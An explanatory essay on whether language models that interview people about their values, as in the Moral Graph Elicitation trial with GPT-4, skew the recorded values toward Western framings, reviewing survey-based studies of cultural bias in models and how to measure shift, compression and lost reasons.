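# Do language models skew the values they elicit toward Western framings?

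## How does a language model turn interviews into values and upgrade options?

AI developers have to decide how a chatbot should behave when users disagree about what a good answer would be, such as when someone asks for advice about an abortion. Some researchers want the public to settle such cases. In some of their proposals, a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more of it, asks people most of the questions about their values. It then writes the values down, merges those that look alike and suggests which values might improve on others. This is called model mediation, because the language model stands between a person and the record of what that person values.

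Language models often answer questionnaires about values much as people do in societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which psychologists call WEIRD. These societies supply most participants in psychological research, although most people live elsewhere. When a model with this leaning interviews a teacher in Nigeria or a shopkeeper in China, it may interpret their answers too much as if a Westerner had given them.

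Much of the evidence for a Western skew comes from the World Values Survey (WVS), which repeatedly asks people in many countries the same questions. *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards* (2024) uses the ethical values section of the survey's seventh wave (2017 to 2020), in which people in 55 countries gave their views on 19 topics such as divorce, euthanasia, political violence and cheating on taxes. Respondents read the questions in their country's main languages, and the study averaged their answers into one rating per country and topic. Averages are easy to compare with a model's answers, but they hide minority views and how divided each country is.

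An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together, so a computer can find similar texts by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

Moral Graph Elicitation (MGE) is a mediated method from start to finish. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* and tested it on 500 Americans. They wanted an alignment target, which they define as a data structure that engineers can turn into an objective for training a model. In MGE the target is a moral graph, a network of values with arrows marking which value participants judged wiser in a given context. They leave the training to future work.

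OpenAI paid for the trial. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the authors' own research organisation, published the first account of it, *OpenAI x DFT*, in October 2023, under the method's older name, Democratic Fine-Tuning. *OpenAI x DFT* also explains why the authors prefer interviews to questionnaires. WVS respondents say whether they think we depend too much on science and not enough on faith, but not why. The authors suspect that respondents would agree far more if they listed their reasons. The trial cannot test this hypothesis about people across the world because its participants were American.

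### What MGE counts as a value

Earlier exercises in public input collected whatever people typed. In Collective Constitutional AI, where the public submits statements and votes on them, the "shared values" included that the AI should be fun and that it should not give advice. Klingefjord and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a vote for such a statement what the voter values, or whether the next voter values the same thing. So they first define what counts as a value, in three steps.

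The method starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria used in choice that are not merely instrumental. For example, when choosing a restaurant to meet an old friend, you might look for one that is open and that allows the intimacy you want from the evening. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because only it connects the choice to something you cherish.

Next, they define an attentional policy as anything a person pays attention to when making a choice. A policy that passes Taylor's test is a constitutive attentional policy, meaning that the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is then a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in a shared context of choice.

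This definition is more precise than a word like "honesty", which it separates into several values. One person attends to doubts about their own claim and to the line between fact and speculation; the paper calls this value Epistemic Humility. Another attends to phrasings that a listener could misread (Honest Exchange), and a third to bodily sensations of openness or constriction while speaking (Embodied Authenticity).

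The authors, not the language model, chose this definition. They took it from philosophers of choice and agency, chiefly Taylor and Ruth Chang, and it may suit some moral traditions better than others. For example, a commandment binds a believer even if the believer doesn't find attending to it part of living well. Any such misfit would also arise with a human interviewer, so it should not be attributed to the model.

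### From a chat to a card

A participant starts by picking one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT:

- **Abortion.** A Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what she should do.
- **Parenting.** A parent has a ten-year-old son who refuses to do his homework and spends all his time at the computer. How can the parent make him behave?
- **Weapons.** A user asks which weapons the rioters of January 6th used.

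The chatbot, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, asks what ChatGPT should take into account when it responds. Most people reply with a rule, a goal or a slogan. The chatbot's job is to get from there to attentional policies, and its instructions give it four strategies:

- **Similar choices.** It asks what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value in question. Interviews usually start here.
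- **Underlying good.** If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it asks what they attend to in deciding that the rule is right, and what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- **The user's history.** If that fails, it asks for a story from the participant's own life in which they lived by this value or a similar one.
- **Role models.** If no story comes to mind, it asks about someone the participant admires for embodying the value, and what that person would attend to.

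GPT-4 writes the questions as it goes, so no two participants get the same interview. Once it has a set of policies, it checks with the participant that the policies are constitutive and not merely instrumental. The Meaning Alignment Institute, the authors' organisation, goes further on one of its pages, claiming that the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting values in people's minds", but it gives no measurement to support this.

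A separate prompt then turns the policies into a values card. Every card has a title, a one- or two-line summary and a bulleted list of attentional policies. For example, the summary of Igniting Curiosity, a card from the parenting question, is about sparking real curiosity in the user. Its policies include moments when the user's eyes light up and opportunities to guide the user toward a passion. The summaries describe what ChatGPT should do, although the interview is largely about what the participant has done. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

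The paper includes one full interview, which shows how the strategies work and how much influence a participant's corrections can have. Answering the abortion question, the participant first called abortion murder and said to tell the girl to do what Jesus would want. GPT-4 asked for a personal story, then asked several times what the participant had attended to. It eventually produced a card called Religious Adherence, about helping users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for fellow Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card concerned the participant's personal values and would not guide conversations with all users, which is hard to reconcile with the exercise's purpose of building one target from everyone's cards. It twice asked whether the card was acceptable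 as written, then ended the interview without offering a revised one.

After GPT-4 drafts a card, the system checks it against existing cards before showing the participant anything, a step described only in an appendix. The system finds similar cards using embeddings of the attentional policies alone, and a prompted language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. If one does, the participant sees that canonical card, first written for somebody else, and says how well it represents them. If none does, the new card joins the pool. The main text describes this stage more simply, as a participant editing a card until satisfied. Both descriptions can be true, but a participant whose draft matched an existing card judges that card without having seen the one GPT-4 wrote from their own interview.

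### From cards to a ranking

A model also needs a way to choose between cards that conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues reject averaging and plain voting, arguing that both discard context and reward "the fat middle of wisdom". Instead, they ask participants to compare how wise values are in a given context. Value A is wiser than value B in a context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs to choose by B there, because A clarified what was really important about B or balanced it with something else that matters.

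This question would seem odd without context, so the system presents it as a story. In the background, a prompt groups cards that could plausibly be less wise and wiser versions of each other, and GPT-4 writes an upgrade story about a fictional person who moves from one to the other. In one story, a narrator who used to live by Inspiring Discipline comes to live by Igniting Curiosity. GPT-4 also writes the contexts, which are short phrases such as "When motivation is an issue". Each participant reads three stories, which the system selects by the distance between the embeddings of the values involved and the participant's own, and answers yes, no or not sure when asked whether the person in the story became wiser.

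The paper turns votes into an arrow if a majority agrees. The Meaning Alignment Institute gives a stricter rule. It discards an arrow if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way, or if the answers are spread too widely over the four options it lists, one of which is that the two values are merely parallel concerns.

The last step uses no language model. PageRank, an algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages, gives a high score to a page if pages with high scores link to it. In MGE the links run from the less wise value to the wiser one. In its standard form the score of a value v is

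PR(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(u)/L(u)

where N is the number of values, the sum runs over every value u with an arrow to v, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Take three values and two arrows, B → A and A → D. B has no incoming arrow and scores 0.05. A gets the same base plus 0.85 times B's score, which makes 0.0925, and D ends up at about 0.129. (Implementations differ in how they treat a value with no outgoing arrow, but the order stays the same.) A and D have one incoming arrow each, yet D wins because it also inherits the support behind A. The authors want exactly this: people who preferred A to B lend weight to D without having compared D with anything. It assumes that judgements of wisdom are transitive, and the authors say that their data support this for about one step.

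They tried to show that the ranking moves the values of people with relevant experience to the top. They used a prompt to search the abortion interviews for participants who had had or considered an abortion, and found 60. The most common value among them was Informed Autonomy, which appeared in 22% of those interviews. As votes accumulated, that card rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. One card in one scenario is weak evidence for a general claim about expertise. We also can't learn much about mediation from it, since many Americans might have put a card about autonomy near the top without any help.

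### The trial of 2023

The authors recruited 500 participants through Prolific, an online platform that supplies people for studies, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant finished in 15 minutes. An average session used about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The final graph had 85 values, after merging, and 100 arrows. For comparison, the authors ran two exercises, each with 300 Americans, on Pol.is, the voting platform behind Collective Constitutional AI.

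The two published accounts of the trial report different figures, and neither explains the difference. The Meaning Alignment Institute counts 71 candidate arrows with enough votes to consider, two of which it dropped because people disagreed about the direction. The later paper reports 100 arrows, with unresolved conflicts in about 4% of cases. Both conflict figures are low, which the authors interpret as a sign that people agree about wisdom once slogans are set aside. That interpretation depends on how much of the agreement the stories themselves produced.

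Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards carry over to new situations. Participants saw six cards, some from the question they had picked and some from the other two, and chose those that would be wise to apply. They chose cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise. The result fits equally well with many cards being so broadly agreeable that a person answering about January 6th would find a card from an abortion interview just as apt.

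### Where the model chooses and what a participant can do about it

| Step | What the model or an embedding settles | What the participant sees | What the participant can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Which strategy to use, the wording of every question, the paraphrase of earlier answers | The whole chat | Answer, correct, refuse |
| Filtering | Which criteria look constitutive and which merely instrumental | The model's questions about them | Object in the chat |
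| Card | Title, summary, policies, level of detail | A finished card | Ask for changes |
| Merging | Whether the draft matches an existing card | The existing card, if there is a match | Say how well it fits |
| Contexts | The phrase that names the situation | The phrase, when voting | Vote with it in view |
| Candidate upgrades | Which two values to compare, and which one comes second | Three pairs | Vote on those three |
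| Upgrade story | The plot and the reasons for the change | The finished story and both cards | Answer yes, no or not sure |

Participants have less influence as the process goes on. In the interview they can argue in their own words, but when they vote they react to pairs, contexts and stories that GPT-4 wrote. Neither account of the trial describes a way for them to propose an upgrade or rewrite a story they find false.

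The 85 values form 3,570 possible pairs, and the final graph has 100 arrows. This gap overstates the influence of the model's selection, because many of the missing pairs would make no sense, such as a value from the parenting question paired with one about riot weapons. Still, participants never had the chance to connect most pairs. Five hundred people with three stories each could cast at most 1,500 votes, or about 15 per arrow on average. Even if the graph records every vote accurately, its shape can depend largely on which pairs the model put to the vote. PageRank spreads this effect, because one arrow changes the scores of values several steps away.

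None of this shows that GPT-4 pushed anyone's values in a Western direction. Every participant lived in the United States, so the trial can't distinguish the model's supposed Western leaning from the participants' own culture.

### What the authors concede, and what has happened since

Klingefjord and colleagues tested only Americans because of cost. They write that it remains to be seen how well the elicitation works in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

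They also list model bias as a limitation, but only for the step that generates stories. The stories depend on GPT-4's ability to make a change of values look plausible, and the authors say more work is needed to determine how far a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' chats as a possible remedy. They do not extend the warning to the interview, the writing of cards or the merging, although GPT-4 chooses words or options in all three. This is a little surprising, since elsewhere in the paper they argue against leaving values implicit in a model because its training data may have unfairly biased those values.

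The other limitations have less to do with culture. The process takes time and computing power. The method can't resolve conflicts that are purely about power, because no wiser value would settle them. A value that is right for a human adviser may not be right for a machine. A graph of human values can't exceed human wisdom, and fine-tuning on it takes more steps than fine-tuning on a written constitution.

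The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a second trial early on. In October 2023 it announced that it wanted a graph with 100 cases instead of three and participants from around the world, and estimated that recruitment and computing would cost $50,000. The team described a different follow-up to donors. In *Wise AI*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, Klingefjord asked for money to generate synthetic data according to the same theories of moral learning, fine-tune an open model on it, and have crowd workers assess the result. That would test a trained model's answers, but not the elicitation of values from a new population.

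No later MGE study with a newer model, or with participants outside the United States, appears to have been published. The Meaning Alignment Institute had announced none in the titles of its posts up to February 2026. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which all three inventors of MGE co-wrote, is the fullest recent statement from this group. It describes the method again, cites the American sample as evidence, and lists as an open question whether approaches like MGE can capture collective values across "larger, more diverse populations".

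In the same paper, Edelman and colleagues warn that when values emerge from long dialogues with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what users would have reported by themselves from what the model suggested and they simply accepted. They direct this warning at methods that store values as free text, and they offer the structured card as part of the solution. However, the warning applies to MGE more than they acknowledge. The card's structure probably does help against slogans, but it does much less to prevent suggestion, because the language model still fills in the card.

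## What would count as a Western skew?

Mediation by a model causes a Western skew if it systematically moves recorded values toward those typical of WEIRD societies. A model can fill in a card with words that a participant never used and still describe that person correctly. It can also describe people inaccurately in ways that have nothing to do with the West, for instance by making everyone sound more patient than they are. One misread interview in Lagos could be an accident, but a thousand misread in the same direction would probably reflect a systematic change.

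Mediation could change a record in three ways that are easy to confuse. The average may move toward the WEIRD answer. Differences between groups may shrink, which is called compression. The record may also omit a reason or obligation that a participant gave, even if it keeps the conclusion.

### Shift and compression

In an invented example, people in three countries rate how acceptable divorce is on a ten-point item, and their averages are 2, 4 and 8. Country C, which averages 8, is the WEIRD one. A model then interviews the same people and writes up their values, and someone scores the write-ups on the same scale. The averages are now 6, 7 and 8.

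| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people hold | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Mediated record | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| A shift alone | 4 | 6 | 10 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Compression alone | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 | 2 |
| Two countries swapped | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 | 6 |

The mean in the mediated record has risen from 4.7 to 7 and the range has fallen from 6 to 2, so the record has both problems. Country C's figure hasn't changed, so a researcher who ran the trial only there would find nothing wrong. MGE's American trial is in roughly that position.

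The other rows show that one change can occur without the other, and that a record can be wrong even when its mean and range are both correct. In the last row, for example, the record has the correct mean and range but swaps A and B.

A single cause can produce both a shift and compression. Suppose mediation moves every country the same share s of the way toward the WEIRD answer w, so that a true value v becomes v + s(w − v). With w = 8 and s = 2/3, the recorded values are 6, 6.7 and 8, close to those in the invented record. The mean rises by s times its distance from w, and the range shrinks to (1 − s) times its old size. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that language models in general do something similar, narrowing human expression toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthier populations rather than toward a neutral centre.

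The mean is a poor test for Western skew if the WEIRD country's value is in the middle. If the true values are 2, 5 and 8, and 5 is the Western value, the same pull gives 4, 5 and 6. Both other values have moved toward the Western one, but the mean is still 5. It is safer to measure how far each country's recorded value is from the WEIRD answer before and after mediation. Measuring this over many items is also safer, because in this example a pull toward the West looks the same as a pull toward the middle.

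None of this implies that 8 is a bad answer; the record is wrong because people in A didn't give it.

Real data show why the measures need to be separate. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four recent models to estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday situations. They measured compression by dividing the spread between societies in the models' estimates by the spread in the survey. A ratio of 1 would mean no compression. The models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.33 in the invented example. A general tendency to avoid extreme ratings doesn't explain this, because within a society the models spread their ratings across situations more widely than the respondents did. The models also did poorly at estimating which societies were stricter about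 a given behaviour, with an average correlation with the survey of between 0.23 and 0.33.

When Eriksson and colleagues asked four models for ratings without naming a society, three gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. But the ratings given by actual Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies. So "toward the West" could mean toward the values Westerners hold or toward a model's estimate of those values, and only the first fits the definition of a Western skew. These models were estimating norms, however, and a model that estimates Nigerians' norms badly might still accurately record what a Nigerian tells it.

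A shift can also occur without people becoming more alike. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised strangers on dilemmas, some after discussing them with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Compared with people who only read a fixed AI-written text, those who chatted moved toward personal interests, and away from duties to others and tradition, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The researchers detected no convergence in how people ranked their values, although with 50 people in each condition they could have missed a modest one. By the next task, which involved no AI, the shift had almost disappeared. The strength of people's priorities had become less varied by then, but their order still had not.

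### The missing reason

Two people can both score 2 on divorce, one because she made a vow before God and the other because he thinks children suffer. If a model writes down the second reason for both, the mean and range of the scores don't change.

A similar change appears in the interview with a Christian participant that Klingefjord and colleagues published. The participant objected to abortion on the grounds that God forbids killing and that the baby feels pain and has a soul. GPT-4 wrote a card called Religious Adherence, with four attentional policies: situations where the user's religious beliefs guide decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that align with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. The card omits both God's prohibition on killing and the baby, and it adds "loyalty" and "blessing", words the participant never used.

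An obligation on everyone became the participant's own commitment. That is arguably a move toward a liberal, individual view of religion, but the participant was American, and one card can't establish a pattern. Every card leaves something out, so a missing reason counts toward a Western skew only if cards omit some kinds of reason more than others, such as duties to God, parents or a community more often than personal fulfilment.

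Language models have replaced a text's reasons with different ones before. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from 2021 in which an early GPT-3 summarised texts from several cultures. The model turned a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration, and presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty. Its summaries of United Nations documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had already agreed on the wording. That version of GPT-3 no longer exists and had almost none of the later training that teaches models to follow instructions, so the results are better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it happens now.

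### What should the record match?

All of these changes are relative to a baseline. The top row of the table provides it in the invented example, but nobody has such a baseline for real people.

The participant's unassisted words are an obvious baseline, since the model hasn't influenced them. They make losses easy to catch, because anyone can check whether a reason in the opening message reappears on the card. But a card that matched these words perfectly might only preserve the slogan that the participant started with. Charles Taylor, whose idea of a value MGE builds on, rejected the view that people's descriptions of themselves are beyond correction. He called that view the incorrigibility thesis, according to Rothfork's teaching notes on one of his essays, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Papers 2 Questions & Answers #4*. Rahman and colleagues also cite earlier research in which merely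 asking people about their values changed what they reported, so even unassisted words aren't entirely free of outside influence.

A human interviewer could get past the slogans, but human and AI interviews differ in other ways too. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained human or an AI system. Both kinds of interview lasted about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text. Differences between the two sets of answers could therefore come from how much people said as well as from culture. People may also be less open with a person. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports that human interviews produced richer and more authentic examples, while participants spoke more frankly to an AI about sensitive matters such as academic dishonesty. If the same holds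 for abortion, human interviews would give a better record of some views but a worse record of the ones people hide. The interviewer's own culture could also affect the answers.

That leaves a reader from the participant's own culture, who could notice assumptions that an outsider would miss. But Taylor argues in *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) that we can defend a reading of someone's words only by appealing to other readings, and only to people who already share an understanding of the language. So two readers from Lagos who disagree about a card may have nothing further to appeal to. Taylor thinks we have to live with this uncertainty.

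People in the same country hold different values, but a reader may judge one person's views by what is typical of the country. Suppose a woman in a conservative country thinks divorce is fine. If a model records this correctly and a local reader finds it suspiciously foreign, the comparison will wrongly count it as a Western skew.

The unassisted words seem best for checking whether reasons were lost, and the local reader seems best for checking whether they were misunderstood. The human interviewer is most useful for finding out whether the model causes the skew at all.

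### The model or the method?

MGE's questions about personal choices follow from its theory of values, and a human interviewer using the same script would ask them too. The script is meant to elicit meaningful choices, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as choices bound up with one's character or identity. A participant who thinks right conduct is a matter of law, rank or family duty may have little to say about such choices, or may come up with some to be helpful.

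Ruth Chang's contribution to MGE is the idea of a "more comprehensive value", one that shows how to balance two others. Someone who holds that a divine command settles the matter will think a value that balances the command against other concerns is misguided rather than wiser, whether GPT-4 or a graduate student wrote it.

In principle, the method's contribution to the skew is easy to separate from the model's. In country A, people hold 2 and the mediated record gives 6. If trained local interviewers using MGE's script recorded 4, the method would account for two of the four points and the model for the other two. If they also recorded 6, the script would have to change, because replacing GPT-4 with a less Western model would not reduce the skew.

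Real interviews would be messier, because the script doesn't fully determine the model's questions. In the printed interview, the participant opened with a rule, and GPT-4 immediately responded with a request for a personal story, although its instructions reserve this for participants who can't answer an earlier question. Both the method and the model shaped that question. The American trial had no human interviewers, so it can't separate their influences.

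### When new words are better words

Defenders of mediation can fairly object that a changed wording may be an improvement. Taylor supports them, since he holds that a successful interpretation makes clear a meaning that was "originally present in a confused, fragmentary, cloudy form", and that the same meaning can have more than one expression. In Rothfork's notes he goes further and says a good account of people should "make the agent's doings clearer than they were to him". Klingefjord and colleagues say that participants left with a better idea of what mattered to them. They regard the Religious Adherence card as progress, "a substantial reduction in ideology", so on their theory the obligation that seems to have been lost may have been a slogan. The winning card in that part of the moral graph, Faith-anchored personal growth, goes even further toward the user's own conscience and personal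 relationship with their faith.

Taylor gives the best reply in the same lecture. He warned that scholars from a dominant culture can "correct" how other people understand themselves by substituting their own terms, and then count every difference as the other people's mistake. He proposed a "language of perspicuous contrast", which would describe both ways of life as alternative human possibilities without using the vocabulary of either. Religious Adherence fails this test because it describes faith as something each user has, which is one of the two positions in dispute, and leaves no way to express the other, that one faith is true for everybody.

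Evidence can partly settle which side is right about a given card. Convergence between countries won't settle it, because both sides expect it. The inventors of MGE think people agree more once they give their reasons, and their critics think the model makes everyone sound alike. The two sides do differ on which values people should end up with. If interviews clarify what people value, a model trained mostly on Chinese data should lead Nigerian participants to much the same values as GPT-4 does. If those values change with the model, at least one of the models is distorting them.

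How long a change in wording lasts should also help to distinguish learning from influence. People who have come to understand themselves better should keep the new wording and use it unprompted when they face a new choice. The shift that Rahman and colleagues measured had faded by the next task, which looks more like a passing influence than learning.

A third kind of evidence is prediction. If a card is clearer than what the participant said, a stranger who reads only the card should be better at guessing the participant's other judgements than one who reads only the original words. The printed interview lets us try this once. From the Religious Adherence card, a stranger would guess that the participant wants ChatGPT to help a Muslim follow Islam, but the participant refused exactly that twice. Prediction isn't sufficient, though. Taylor insists that an account must also make sense of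 people as agents with purposes of their own, and a card could let a stranger guess every answer this participant would give about abortion while leaving out the commandment.

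## Do language models answer values surveys like Western respondents?

The main reason to expect a Western skew comes from studies in which researchers give a model a values survey and compare its answers with those of people in dozens of countries. The model doesn't interview anyone in these studies, so they don't test whether its own leaning carries over into the interviews it conducts.

### How a model takes a survey

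Researchers give the model a question and its response options, such as whether most people can be trusted or one needs to be very careful, and ask it to choose. To measure the model's default leaning, they give it no identity or tell it to answer as "an average human being". They can also tell it to answer as a typical Nigerian, which tests what it has learned about Nigerians. Researchers describe results from both methods as alignment with Nigeria, but only the default answers directly test whether a model leans toward the West.

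A model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers either ask it many times and count the answers or measure the probability it assigns to each option. Either way, they get a distribution of answers to compare with that of a country's survey respondents.

One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how many steps they move. Suppose a question has four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Half of a country chooses "agree", half chooses "disagree", and a model always chooses "agree". Half of the model's answers would have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5, or 0.17 after dividing by the maximum of 3. If the half that chose "disagree" had chosen "strongly disagree" instead, the distance would double. A divided country will therefore look distant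 from a model that always gives the same answer, even if that answer is popular there.

### What the −0.70 in "Which Humans?" measures

Later studies often cite *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) as evidence that models are WEIRD. The researchers asked an OpenAI model WVS questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-3.5. After cleaning the data, they compared the model's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

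Atari and colleagues calculated the paper's best-known figure, a correlation of −0.70, in two steps. For each nation, they first correlated people's average answers with the model's across all the variables to score how well the model matched that population. They then correlated these scores with each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which they had for 49 nations. The distances came from Muthukrishna and colleagues (2020), who had compared populations' answers to earlier waves of the WVS using a statistic adapted from population genetics.

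The correlation of −0.70 means that the model tended to match people less well the more their culture differed from that of the United States. Squaring it gives 0.49, so cultural distance from the United States statistically accounts for about half of the variation in the scores.

The distances and the scores both come from WVS answers, so the researchers' check of the scores against outside data is useful. The scores had a correlation of 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and income per person. Both correlations are stronger than the one with cultural distance, which suggests that the model resembled prosperous societies more than it resembled the United States specifically. The model's nearest neighbours were WEIRD countries, but it was an outlier on two of the 20 main components of the data, so it didn't answer quite like any population.

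The paper's abstract attaches the −0.70 to "cognitive psychological tasks", but the researchers calculated it from the survey answers. They ran two cognitive tasks separately:

- **Grouping.** The model saw three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and picked the two that were most closely related. WEIRD people more often pair hair with beard, which belong to the same category, while others more often pair hair with shampoo, which are used together. The model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.
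- **Self-description.** The model listed ten ways an average person might complete a sentence starting "I am". It mostly gave personal characteristics, as WEIRD people do, while people elsewhere more often mention their family and social roles.

The self-description task may be more relevant to elicitation than the survey is. A model that portrays people as defining themselves by their personal characteristics could easily write a values card that leaves out someone's duty as a daughter or neighbour. But the task used only one prompt about an average person and gave the model no real person's words to work from.

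### Where models fall on the map of world cultures

The Inglehart–Welzel map reduces a society's values to two numbers. According to *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026), these come from ten WVS indicators: happiness, trust, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, the justifiability of homosexuality and abortion, national pride, and indices of post-materialism and autonomy. The first number places a society between survival values, which stress economic and physical security, and self-expression values, such as tolerance of diversity. The second runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how much a society emphasises religion, family and authority.

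In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024), Tao, Viberg and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on this map among 107 countries and territories. They asked each model the ten questions in English, using ten wordings of "average human being" (one for GPT-3, which OpenAI had discontinued), and averaged the results. GPT-4o was very close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and farthest from Jordan, at 4.10. Its average distance from all countries was 2.42, about the same as the 2.39 for GPT-3, released four years earlier.

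GPT-4 matters most here because it conducted MGE's interviews. The version Tao and colleagues tested was closest to Australia (a distance of 0.86), Iceland (0.97) and New Zealand (0.98), and farthest from Jordan (4.19). Like the other four models, it leaned toward self-expression, but it was close to the global average on the traditional–secular dimension. The map therefore gives little reason to think GPT-4 made MGE's interviews about abortion more secular, and more reason to suspect it favoured personal expression.

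Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in everyday conversations, although people's answers to the World Values Survey do correlate with their behaviour.

The same leaning appeared in at least one replication. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers the same ten questions and compared the models with 88 countries. They could place ten of the models on the map, and all ten fell in the self-expression half. The table gives some of their positions.

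| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|
| Average GPT model in Tao and colleagues | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B (French) | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi-6B (Chinese) | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Chinese) | 1.81 | 3.96 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model in the test, leaned less toward self-expression than GPT-4o. This could be progress, but the two models come from different companies, and Nguyen and Ahmad found that a model's position can change a lot with the tone of the prompt. The self-expression half also isn't the same as the West, since it includes countries such as Uruguay. Two models are missing because they refused to answer some questions. One was AceGPT, the only model tested that is aimed at Arabic speakers, which refused the question about national pride.

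Although a Chinese company built Yi-6B, it ended up almost exactly where Tao and colleagues' average GPT model did. This complicates checking GPT-4's interviews against a Chinese model's. If both models lean toward self-expression, they might agree only because they share that leaning.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also finds a Western default, but in a different part of the West, with models told to answer as a "typical person" falling in the Catholic European zone of the map. Their answers also varied much less than those of real respondents, so the models understated disagreement within a population as well as getting the average wrong.

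### Western, or rich?

WEIRD bundles five properties together, and two studies from 2025 tried to separate them. They disagree about which matters most.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, gave WVS questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. BLOOM's training text covers 46 languages, and Qwen's training focused on Chinese and English. The prompt named no country. For each model, the researchers ranked the surveyed countries by how similar people's answers were to the model's, then compared that ranking with how the countries ranked on each letter of WEIRD. They classified countries as Western or not based on the political scientist Samuel Huntington's work, and used figures for schooling, industrial performance, income and political rights for the other four letters.

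They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. All five models scored above zero on all five letters of WEIRD. The highest score was GPT-3.5's 0.42 for "Democratic". Ignoring ties, this means that if you picked two countries at random, the more democratic one would match GPT-3.5 better about 71% of the time. BLOOM, the least WEIRD model, scored 0.30 for "Democratic" and 0.11 for "Western", where GPT-3.5 scored 0.28. Income was weakly related to similarity, with scores between 0.15 and 0.18 for every model.

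By contrast, income mattered most in *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the Cognitive Science Society. The study used the Wasserstein distance to compare GPT-3.5 Instruct's answers to 47 WVS questions on social values with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The researchers chose this older model because GPT-4 refused more questions and tended to put nearly all its probability on one option. When they entered all five WEIRD traits into one regression, only "Rich" (standardised coefficient −0.47) and "Western" (−0.32) clearly predicted how far the model's answers were from a country's. The coefficients are negative because the distance was smaller for richer and Western countries.

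Part of the disagreement comes from the methods. Zhou and colleagues looked at each letter of WEIRD separately, whereas Qi and colleagues held the other four constant. Rich countries also tend to be well educated, industrialised and democratic, and about 60 countries are too few to separate five overlapping properties with much confidence. Atari and colleagues' correlation of 0.85 with income per person supports the emphasis on wealth. So does a study of seven models and 64 countries by Liu, Kaneko and Chu, as summarised in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026). In that study, the best-matched populations were the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and the worst-matched were Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh.

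The answer affects where to test an elicitation method next. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Instruct represented East Asian countries and Russia relatively well, although the prompt in that analysis named each country. If prosperity matters as much as they think, a successful trial in Japan would be little evidence that the method works in a poor country. Of the three countries that MGE's inventors mention, Nigeria would then be a harder test than the United Arab Emirates.

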